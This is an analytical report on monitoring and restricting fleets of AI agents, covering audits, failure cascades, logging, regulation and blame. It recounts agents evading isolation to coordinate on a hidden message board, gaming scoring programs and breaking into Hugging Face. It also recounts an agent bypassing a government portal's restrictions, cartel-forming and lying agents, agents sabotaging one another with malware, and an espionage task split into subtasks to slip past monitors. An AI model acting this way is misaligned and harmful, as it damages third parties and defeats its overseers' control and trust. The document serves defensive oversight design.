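An audit can mislead even if neither the agents nor the market has changed, because an agent looking for the best offer doesn't pick one at random. Suppose 1 in 100 offers comes from a fake supplier, and fake suppliers always quote the lowest price. An agent that takes the cheapest of ten offers will choose a fake one about 10% of the time. With 100 offers, that rises to 63%. Telling agents to search more thoroughly would therefore greatly increase the company's losses, even though the share of fake offers stays at 1%.

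*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies this effect in surrogate models, which predict the results of expensive experiments so that researchers can decide what to try. Ma and Zhao trained two models the same way and tested both on random candidates. The models' predictions were too optimistic by more than a set tolerance for 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates, respectively.

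Each model then chose the best of 1,000 candidates many times. The first model's choice never fell short of the model's prediction by more than the tolerance, while the second's always did. The models made errors about equally often, so an average error rate can't show that the second model's errors were on the candidates it ranked highest.

Ma and Zhao conclude that an auditor should "audit the workflow, not the distribution". The auditor repeatedly draws a set of candidates, lets the model choose one and checks that choice. About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, consistent with the rule of three.

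Reviewers who sample the fleet's completed purchases already follow this advice, because they check what the agents chose. Reviewers who instead test whether agents can sort randomly chosen offers into real and fake ones don't follow it, because an agent might do very well and still pick the one fake offer designed to win.

Ma and Zhao treat a successful audit as a licence for one model and one task, which expires when either changes. When they gave the models new targets, repeating the audit took no more than the original 120 evaluations, and all 24 renewed licences held. A general measure of how well the models ranked candidates barely changed, so it wouldn't have shown that the old licences were out of date. The tests used design problems, in which the candidates don't react to the search. A licence for a purchasing agent might expire sooner, because suppliers do react.

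### Regulators that change their own rules

An operator who detects a change still has to work out what to do about it. Ashby worked on this problem before he named the law of requisite variety. He showed mathematically that a system can appear to reorganise itself spontaneously if one of its variables can only jump between fixed values, as the conductivity of an electric switch does (Ashby, 1947). He called a system ultrastable if it uses such jumps to become stable again after its surroundings change.

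In a lecture on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) explains that Ashby thought many organisms face two kinds of disturbance. Small ones often disturb the main variables, and occasionally a larger change alters the conditions under which the organism responds to the small ones. An ultrastable system has a feedback loop for each kind. The first makes routine corrections according to the current rules, and the second changes those rules only when the essential variables go out of bounds.

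Ashby's homeostat was a machine built on this principle. According to the editors' introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the machine kept a few essential variables within a safe range under many conditions. When conditions pushed a variable out of that range, the machine switched to a new configuration.

In the invented fleet, the first loop would be the monitor and reviewers who block individual payments. The second could be a rule that when weekly losses exceed a limit, agents may buy only from suppliers the company has used before. The company only has to measure its losses to apply this rule. It doesn't need to know which new kind of fraud caused them or to have predicted the size of the change.

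Ashby's system finds its new rules by trial and error, and an operator that did the same could cause a lot of harm. If one in ten possible sets of rules suits the new market and the company tries them at random, on average nine will fail before one works. If each failure brings the tenfold rise in harm from the earlier example and takes 1.6 days to detect, the search lasts about 14 working days and the fleet takes about 2,900 harmful actions. The second loop also responds only after a variable has left its bounds, which is too late if the company can't undo the harm.

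The operator can avoid most of the search by choosing its fallback rules in advance and testing them while nothing is wrong. It can also give each team its own limit and fallback. This resembles what Di Paolo calls a multistable system, made of several ultrastable parts. If a new fraud affects only software licences, the team that buys them restricts its agents and the other nine continue as before. But if all the agents are copies of a model with the same flaw, each team may discover it separately, after its own losses.

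## What does watching agents one by one miss?

A monitor that checks every action separately can be right about each one and still miss a large loss, because the harm may come from the actions combined. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the invented fleet is allowed to pay a new supplier up to $1,000 without approval. A new supplier advertises cheap paper, and every agent pays it a $500 deposit. Each payment is within the limit, but the company has sent $500,000 to a firm it knows nothing about.

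Agents can also drive up the prices their own company pays. If agents from two teams bid on the last batch of chairs, and each has instructions to beat the highest bid by 2%, the price more than doubles within 36 bids. A reviewer who looked at any one bid would see a small, reasonable increase. They would have to compare the two agents' records to notice that the company was bidding against itself.

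Agents that share files and memories can come to treat one agent's error as fact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, which looks harmless on its own. But other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

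A shared tool can spread errors even faster. If a currency converter that all 1,000 agents use starts returning old exchange rates, the company may overpay by a few dollars on every foreign order without any single payment looking wrong.

People can also deliberately split a harmful task among agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes a hacking group that had Claude break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks and give them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the subtasks as an attack. Anderson also cites research by Makins and others in which monitoring each agent's record separately failed to catch this method.

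### Finding the pairs that matter

Telukunta and colleagues write the risk of a group of agents as

group risk = sum of the agents' own risks + sum of the risks from pairs + risks from larger groups

Tests on single agents cover only the agents' own risks. The invented fleet's 499,500 pairs are far too many to test one at a time, but most of them add no risk, because neither agent can affect the other. For one agent's error to reach another, the first has to change something that the second reads or uses, such as a memory, a budget or a supplier's stock. The company can therefore list these shared channels and note who can change each one:

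| Shared channel (illustration) | Agents that can change it | Pairs it can link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten team memories | 100 each | 49,500 |
| Approved supplier list, which all agents read | 5 | 4,985 |
| A supplier's stock of office chairs | 40 | 780 |

These 12 channels link at most 55,265 pairs, or 11% of the total. The supplier list links so few pairs because two agents that can only read it can't affect each other through it. If all 1,000 agents could edit the list, it would link every pair in the fleet.

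Watching 12 channels is much easier than watching 55,265 pairs. In a team memory, for example, the company can record who wrote each entry and on what evidence, and delete entries after a set time. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that every team list its agents' shared channels in a central register, and that the company block the deployment of agents with unlisted shared channels.

However, teams can declare only the channels they know about. Agents may be able to leave messages for one another in order notes, file names or the comment box on a supplier's website. A useful map of channels therefore includes everything one agent can write to and another can read, whatever its intended purpose.

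### How far one failure spreads

Telukunta and colleagues measure the danger of a cascade by its branching factor, k, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If an agent's wrong entry in a shared memory leads two other agents to make bad purchases, that failure has caused two more. One initial failure leads to k failures on average, which lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

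1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

Cascade sizes vary around this average, so the table also gives their standard deviation, assuming the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

| Branching factor k | Average total failures | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 |

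When k is close to 1, most cascades are small but a few are enormous. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a large cascade may continue until it runs out of agents or someone stops it. An operator can easily overlook this because many cascades still end on their own. With k = 1.1, about 82% do, so a few small incidents are weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

An operator can estimate k from past failures if it can trace their causes. If 20 of 100 failures started independently and other failures caused the remaining 80, k is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8. This estimate is too low if the operator misses some of the later failures. Telukunta and colleagues want k to stay below 1 under the heaviest load and suggest testing this by replaying real traffic in a simulation of the whole fleet.

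Splitting shared channels is one way to reduce k. Suppose every failure in the invented fleet puts a wrong entry in a team memory, and each of the other 99 agents in the team has a 1% chance of acting on it. Then k is 0.99, and the average cascade has 100 failures. If the company gives two groups of 50 separate memories, k falls to 0.49 and the average cascade shrinks to about two failures.

Monitoring also reduces k if it stops failures before they spread. With k = 0.9, a monitor that stops half of all failures in time cuts k to 0.45 and the average number of failures per cascade from 10 to 1.8. A monitor with a mediocre detection rate can therefore prevent most of the harm from cascades. But it has to act quickly, so the operator needs automatic limits that stop a group of agents without waiting for a reviewer.

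### Copies that fail together

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another. If the fleet's agents are all copies of a model that misreads a new invoice format, many of them may pay the wrong amount on the day a large supplier starts using that format. None of these failures caused another, so k is zero, and separating the agents' memories wouldn't help.

Shared flaws make average harm rates misleading. The invented fleet takes an average of 20 harmful actions a day. If the actions are independent, the fleet will take between 12 and 29 on about 95% of days. But the average would also be 20 if a shared flaw caused 2,000 harmful actions on one day in 100 and none on the others. At $2,000 per action, the company would lose $4 million on the bad day.

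Reviewers are likely to miss a shared flaw. If harmful actions were independent, 17 days of random checks would have only a 5% chance of finding none. With the shared flaw, there is an 84% chance that none of the 17 days is a bad one.

Anderson distinguishes two ways misbehaviour can become common among agents. They can pick it up from one another, or something in their shared surroundings, such as a popular website, can trigger it in all of them. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others that found spread between agents easy to mitigate, so that risk may be manageable for now. A trigger in the surroundings could affect every copy of an agent at once, even if the operator has blocked all communication between them.

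Using several models should reduce the number of agents that share a given flaw, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so this is only a partial remedy. Mixing models doesn't reliably stop cascades either. The error about the contact list spread among the AI Village agents even though they came from several companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

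The best-documented case of group behaviour among agents happened in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

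A shared obstacle brought many of the agents together. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for ways to trick the scoring program into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Most of the agents also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and that a single internal model accounted for most of the rest.

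The agents also organised themselves. One agent, while it was active, gave out about 10% of assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Someone who saw only one of these runs might have taken it for an ordinary crash.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. METR found that these agents recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". If real agents copy one another this readily, the 1% chance in the team-memory example is far too low. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure may not apply to other agents in a fleet.

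OpenAI's later tests suggest that checking single actions could have helped in this incident, although Arora told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. OpenAI had run the agents without its usual safeguards. When it later applied its automatic review to some of the records, it found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. These tests were preliminary and OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but breaking into another company's servers is harmful even when viewed as a single action. However, a reviewer can't learn from one agent's actions that hundreds of others are working on the same project and have to be stopped too.

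Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the attack. After an alert on 27 June, its staff traced unusual activity to agents that were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they shut down the service because of a security breach, and two days later the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised how significant the communication between agents was. The agents had a new board by 8 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

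OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also developing a way to simultaneously stop all agents of one type or all agents on one task.

### Lessons from financial markets

Automated traders have been interacting for decades, and regulators have investigated some of the results. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report that year by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission put much of the blame on one program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the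 program sold faster. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped this cycle, and prices began to recover.

The program and the traders each followed ordinary rules, and the trouble came from how those rules interacted. But the report didn't settle what caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. While handling 212 small customer orders, that server kept sending orders to the market and made over four million trades. The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had no automatic check comparing its total position with its capital limits. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody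 acted on them. Like OpenAI, Knight had a warning but no procedure for stopping in response to it.

US regulators rely on three main protections against such events:

- Pre-trade limits require brokers to block orders that would exceed set credit or capital limits before the orders reach an exchange.
- Circuit breakers pause trading in a share that moves too far too fast, and in the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.
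- The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012, links the records of each order across brokers and exchanges.

An operator can copy the pre-trade limit almost unchanged. If the invented company caps the fleet's total payments to a new supplier at $20,000 until someone investigates, the cheap-paper supplier receives 40 deposits instead of 1,000. The payment system has to enforce this limit, because an agent that sees only its own payments can't calculate the fleet's total. Reid and colleagues also recommend hard limits on how fast agents act and how much they spend, but warn that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

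Market-wide circuit breakers are harder to apply to fleets of agents. A stock exchange can halt all trading in a share because trading takes place on a few connected systems and the share has a public price. Agents that buy translations or legal advice deal with thousands of separate websites, and no authority can order them all to stop. The operator can pause its own agents, but the other side will carry on. There is also no index to show that prices are out of control. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades, but nobody can take back a delivered translation.

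The audit trail also depends on regulation. Brokers must report their orders in a common format, but a small online shop doesn't have to, and its agent may not keep records at all.

### Experiments with agent markets

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, negotiated with the businesses' agents and paid. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Newer models may be less biased, but the experiment shows a kind of bias that operators should look for.

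A reviewer who reads one purchase can't detect this bias, because accepting a decent first offer is often sensible. The operator can detect it by counting how often the whole fleet accepts the first offer. If the agents are all copies, a supplier that discovered the bias could exploit it 1,000 times by replying instantly with a slightly inflated price.

Agents that sell may cooperate against buyers. Anderson reports on Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that is harder to cheat is also more honest.

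Agents with conflicting goals can do damage even if each goal is harmless. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents working on the same software had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The invented company could create a milder conflict by telling one team's agents to keep large stocks of paper and another's to cancel surplus orders. A reviewer who checked only one of the teams would find its agents following their instructions.

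### Seeing only one side of a deal

An operator can compare the records of its own agents but not those of other companies' agents. When one of its agents negotiates with a supplier's agent, the operator sees the messages between them but not the other agent's instructions or its other deals. Arora told The Indian Express that no company can see everything in such cases because "half of what's happening is on someone else's system". If three suppliers' agents agree to raise prices by 10%, a buyer gets three similar quotes, just as it would if the suppliers' costs had risen.

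The buyer may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced over 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. One fraudster could similarly run a fake supplier and 50 agents that pose as satisfied customers and recommend it.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving every agent, including each copy of the same agent, its own lasting identifier that links it to an accountable person or organisation. A buyer's agent could then count 50 recommendations from one owner's agents as one. The technology to do this inside a single company already exists. But in an open market, nobody has the authority to issue identifiers to everyone, and it isn't clear who would issue them to people who run agents on their own computers. An agent without a verified identity can cheat a buyer and come back under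 another name.

A buyer could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, though it would lose some honest suppliers. It would still have to check the identified agents, because an identifier shows who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is honest. Identifiers also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

Sometimes no single party is clearly at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) uses a mathematical model of people and agents that influence one another to prove that responsibility can't always be fully divided among individuals according to what each caused and could foresee. The result holds only when the agents' autonomy exceeds a threshold, and it depends on the model's other assumptions. Companies can avoid part of the problem by agreeing beforehand who will answer for what, as Reid and colleagues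 suggest.

Shared incident data would help operators learn from each other's failures. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. But reporting an incident may embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting and redacting its Hugging Face report. Voluntary reports will therefore probably leave out some of the worst cases.

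Companies may be more willing to share narrow facts, such as the bank accounts of confirmed fake suppliers. If a fraudster takes $2,000 from each of 50 companies, each company sees one unremarkable loss, but a shared list would show 50 payments to the same account.

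## What can be established afterwards from the records, and at what cost?

A company that learns of a fake supplier's bank account can search its payment records and see within minutes how much its agents sent there. It will take longer to find out why the agents trusted the supplier, whether anyone had authorised the purchases, and whether a reviewer could have stopped the payments. Even a copy of everything the agents read and wrote may not contain the answers.

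### What a useful trace contains

The trace of an agent's purchase should start with the instruction the agent received, who gave it, and the limits that applied, such as a maximum price. It should also identify the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Otherwise, if a fault caused the purchase, an operator that has since updated its agents can't tell which others had the same fault.

The trace also needs a copy of what the agent saw, not just the web address, because a fraudster can change or delete the page after the payment. If a monitor or a person checked the action, the trace should include their verdict, the information they had and the time of each step.

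Each entry needs an identifier so that later entries can refer to it. Suppose one agent notes that a supplier is reliable, and another agent pays that supplier. Unless the payment entry refers to the note, a reviewer has to guess whether the note led to the payment.

An agent's written reasoning can explain an odd decision, but it can also mislead the reader. METR analysed the records of the Hugging Face attack using AI models similar to those that had carried it out. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he calls "very credulous". An operator could have one AI system read only the actions and another read both the actions and the reasoning, then ask a person to examine the cases where they disagree.

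### When a record can answer a question

Janssen asks when a record can settle a legal question of fact, such as whether protected data left a company. By his definition, a record E answers a question D if some procedure f can reliably work out the truth from the record:

f(E) = the correct answer to D

If a question has different answers in two situations that leave identical records, no procedure can answer it correctly from the records in both cases, because it would have to give the same answer for both. Storing more data doesn't help if the additional data are also identical in the two situations.

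Many legal questions ask whether an event of a certain kind was related to another event in a certain way. Janssen's criterion is that a record can answer such a question only if it contains both the type of each event, in terms of the relevant legal category, and the relation between the events. He applies this to four questions:

| Question | What a bare log of actions leaves out |
| --- | --- |
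| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | Whether the data were protected, and whether the recipient was outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | Whether someone had the authority to intervene, and enough time |
| Did confidential information reach people who must not have it? | Whether what they received came from a confidential source |
| Was an agent's authority valid when it acted? | What the authority covered, and whether anyone had revoked it by then |

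The third question arises in banks, which must keep confidential information about planned deals away from their traders. In Janssen's example, company policy allows agent A to read the confidential papers and agent B to send messages to the trading desk. The bank breaks the rule only if information from the papers ends up in B's message.

Here is how the record might look if the agents share a memory:

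| Time (illustration) | Action | Type | Derived from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | A reads file 17 | Confidential deal paper | |
| 10:05 | A writes note 4 | Internal note | File 17 |
| 10:20 | B reads note 4 | Internal note | |
| 10:21 | B sends message 9 | Message to traders | Note 4 |

With all four columns, an investigator can trace message 9 back through note 4 to file 17 and conclude that the information reached the traders. The first two columns alone would look the same if B had ignored the note and passed on a newspaper story. Without the last column, the investigator knows that A read a confidential paper 19 minutes before B wrote to the traders, which is suspicious but is not proof that the information was passed on. Without the third column, they can follow the information but can't tell whether it was confidential.

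The "derived from" column is hard to fill in. One method is taint tracking, in which software marks data from a sensitive source and anything made from that data. A language model can draw on anything in its context, so to avoid missing any use of the note, the software would have to mark every message that B sends after reading it, even though most of them might be harmless. If the software marks only the messages it judges to have used the note, it will sometimes be wrong.

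A stricter definition of the barrier is noninterference. Here, it requires that B's messages would have been the same whatever the confidential papers contained. Nobody can establish this from the record of a single run, because it depends on what would have happened with different papers. The bank could rerun the agents with different papers and compare the messages, but language models often give different answers to the same input, so a difference in the messages might not come from the papers.

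Janssen doesn't claim that a record with types and relations is enough. Someone may have filled it in wrongly or left out the awkward parts. Protection against tampering shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the original entries were true or complete. Information can also move without being recorded, for example when a person reads a figure on one screen and types it into another. The criterion also doesn't cover questions about general patterns, such as whether a fleet treats small suppliers fairly.

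The criterion is close to a truism, since investigators can't answer a question from records that lack the necessary information. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial in practice if companies' records already contain the types and relations. He has planned a test in which three panels of experts answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel gets a bare log, the second also gets the links between events, and the third gets the log, the links and the legal types. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. Janssen has not reported any results, so it is still unclear how much the richer records would help investigators.

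### OpenAI's review of past activity

The largest known search of agents' records began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developer didn't want, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI is now looking for other cases, which include much more than break-ins. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists "agent spam", for example, in which agents post material that somebody else has to clean up.

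Antipov's *50 петабайт улик* (2026) reports that roughly 50 petabytes of records are under review. OpenAI estimates that one person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need 66 million years to read that much ordinary English text. About 7,000 of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips are searching the records backwards, month by month, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or $15 million every 30 days. By comparison, experts in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million.

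AI models first look for cases in which agents changed websites, got round access controls or used passwords and other sensitive data. Several rounds of AI checks narrow the selection, and employees then examine each remaining case. Antipov reports that a case takes them from 45 minutes to several days, because they have to compare the logs with what the model did and what access it had.

At that speed, human time could be the main obstacle even for a much smaller operator. Suppose the invented company searches the last 90 days of its fleet's records, which contain 18 million consequential actions, 1,800 of them harmful. It uses the monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

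| Method (illustration) | Cases for reviewers | Harmful actions among them | Working days for ten reviewers at 45 minutes a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI check | 19,618 | 1,620 | 245 |
| A second AI check that clears 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 3,258 | 1,458 | 41 |

Even with the second check, reviewing three months of records takes the whole team about two months, and nobody reviews new actions during that time. The search also misses 342 harmful actions.

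OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters reports that the company expects its review of the records to take months. So far it has found nothing as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but this finding covers only the records it has searched and the behaviour its AI filters can recognise. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

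A notice from OpenAI doesn't prove that its agents broke in or saw private data. As TechSpot explains, OpenAI also notifies organisations when it can't tell whether they meant the information to be public. This is the gap Janssen describes. OpenAI's fifty petabytes of logs may show every byte an agent downloaded, but only the website's owner may know whether the file was meant to be public.

A website's logs show what visitors did but not always who sent them. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found the attempts consistent with other activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link them to the company. To settle such cases, somebody has to match the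 website's logs with the records of the company suspected of running the agents.

Outsiders may also want to know what a company knew and when. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by a group of US states in August, asks for all materials on OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion and on any internal review. When OpenAI became aware depends on what counts as awareness. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Axios reports that an internal team had seen an agent use the improvised message board about two months earlier, but a record of someone seeing this warning sign doesn't establish that anyone understood it.

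The company under investigation may also control what outsiders can see. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

### Detection delay and exposure

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting figures on medical spending got round restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Antipov reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September, at least nine weeks after the access.

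Such a delay has two parts. The first is the time the operator takes to discover what happened, during which it can't fix the agent. The second is the time it then takes to tell the affected organisation, which may not know until it is told that it should close the gap or check what else went missing. Better monitoring shortens only the first part, because the second depends on how quickly the operator investigates and how sure it wants to be before it reports anything.

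Associated Press describes other cases with long delays. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which Anthropic disclosed 83 days later, on 9 October. Transluce reported the first of the Canadian hacking attempts to the government after 123 days. Neither did much damage, since the police website marked the tip as spam and the Canadian government found no sign of a break-in. Live monitoring can be far quicker. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, OpenAI's system flagged an agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes.

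For harm that repeats, an operator can estimate the cost of a delay:

exposure = harmful actions per day × days undetected × harm per action

Suppose the invented company's agents pay a fake supplier $2,000 five times a day. The bank can reverse payments from the last five days but no older ones:

| Days undetected (illustration) | Exposure | Loss after reversals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10,000 | $0 |
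| 5 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 30 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| 90 | $900,000 | $850,000 |

If reviewers check a random 0.9% of actions, they will find the first of these payments after an average of 111 payments, or 22 days. The average exposure is 111 × $2,000 = $222,000. At 50 payments a day, they would find one in about two days, but the average exposure would be the same. With random sampling, the average exposure to a repeated harm therefore depends on the harm per action and the share of actions checked, but not on how fast the harm occurs.

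The formula assumes that every harmful action does the same amount of harm and that the total harm grows with time. A leak of the whole customer database breaks both assumptions, because nearly all of the information escapes at once. Finding the leak quickly still helps, since customers can change their passwords before anyone uses them, but it doesn't make the data secret again.

### When review comes too late

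Even fast review of complete records can't undo an irreversible action, so an operator that can't tolerate a single instance of an irreversible harm needs a safeguard that acts before the harm occurs.

This follows from the order of events, so it doesn't depend on any theorem in cybernetics. Janssen points out that the good regulator theorem covers only supervisors who can affect what happens next, which excludes someone who merely evaluates the past.

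The argument doesn't apply to every irreversible action. A company can't recover $2,000 from a fraudster who has vanished, but it can survive the loss and learn from it. Many harms are also partly reversible. IT-Administrator's *Nach KI-Ausbrüchen* reports that OpenAI's agents placed users' images on outside image-hosting services in 53 known cases. OpenAI and the hosts have removed most of them, although deleting an image doesn't remove copies made in the meantime.

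Operators can also use old records to test their monitors, which can help prevent future harm. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test shows that the system can detect an attack OpenAI already knew about, which is easier than detecting a new one.

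### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties on records and oversight for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the Act's own terms, the main duties are:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime |
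| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

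The EU postponed these duties before they took effect. The Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

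Whether an agent is high-risk depends mostly on what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The invented purchasing fleet would therefore probably not have these duties, even though it could lose a great deal of money. Data protection law would still apply to any personal data in its records.

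Keeping logs for six months would have covered the delays in the Medicare, Philadelphia and Canadian cases. But the government learned of the Canadian attempts after about four months, so investigators would have had only about two months to examine the logs before they were deleted.

A company can keep logs long enough and still have little evidence of effective oversight. Janssen argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but can't be used to show that oversight under Article 14 was possible if the relevant questions of fact can't be answered from it. He doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular format for records.

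European standards bodies are working on more detailed rules for logging and human oversight. When *AI Agents Under EU Law* appeared in April 2026, these bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year, and the European Commission's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is because the Act distinguishes changes the provider anticipated from "substantial modification" of a system, and a provider that can't reconstruct how an agent's behaviour changed can't show which kind of change it was.

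### Who takes the blame

The person a company names to oversee its agents is an obvious one to blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that human had little control.

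Suppose a company's agent pays a fake supplier at 14:03 and the transfer is final within a second. The alert reaches a reviewer at 14:20 and is logged as "reviewed, no action taken". A manager who reads this later may conclude that the reviewer let the payment through, even though nobody could have stopped it by 14:20.

Janssen's second question, whether a human could have intervened, therefore matters to the reviewer as well as to regulators. Answering it requires a record of when the case reached the reviewer, when the action became final and whether the reviewer had the authority to block it. It would also help to record what the reviewer saw and how many other cases were waiting. For example, a reviewer who had two minutes for a contract that takes 20 minutes to check had the authority to block it but not enough time to find out whether they should.

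Such records could also make it too easy to excuse the company. If nobody could stop the payment, that may be because a manager decided against a one-hour delay on payments to new suppliers. The record should therefore include who set the time limit and the reviewers' workload, and when. Otherwise an investigator who correctly clears the reviewer may also conclude that nobody was at fault.

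## How should an operator decide how much to watch and how much to restrict?

An operator can reduce the losses its agents cause by watching them more closely or by allowing them to do less. These are partial substitutes. If an agent can't spend more than $100, nobody has to check whether it has spent more than that, though somebody may still have to check what it bought.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that giving Claude Code a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox is an enclosed environment in which the agent can change files only in its working directory and connect only to approved servers, and inside it the agent doesn't have to ask permission for each command. The 84% figure measures how much human attention the sandbox saved, but doesn't show whether losses fell too.

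### What each restriction makes unnecessary

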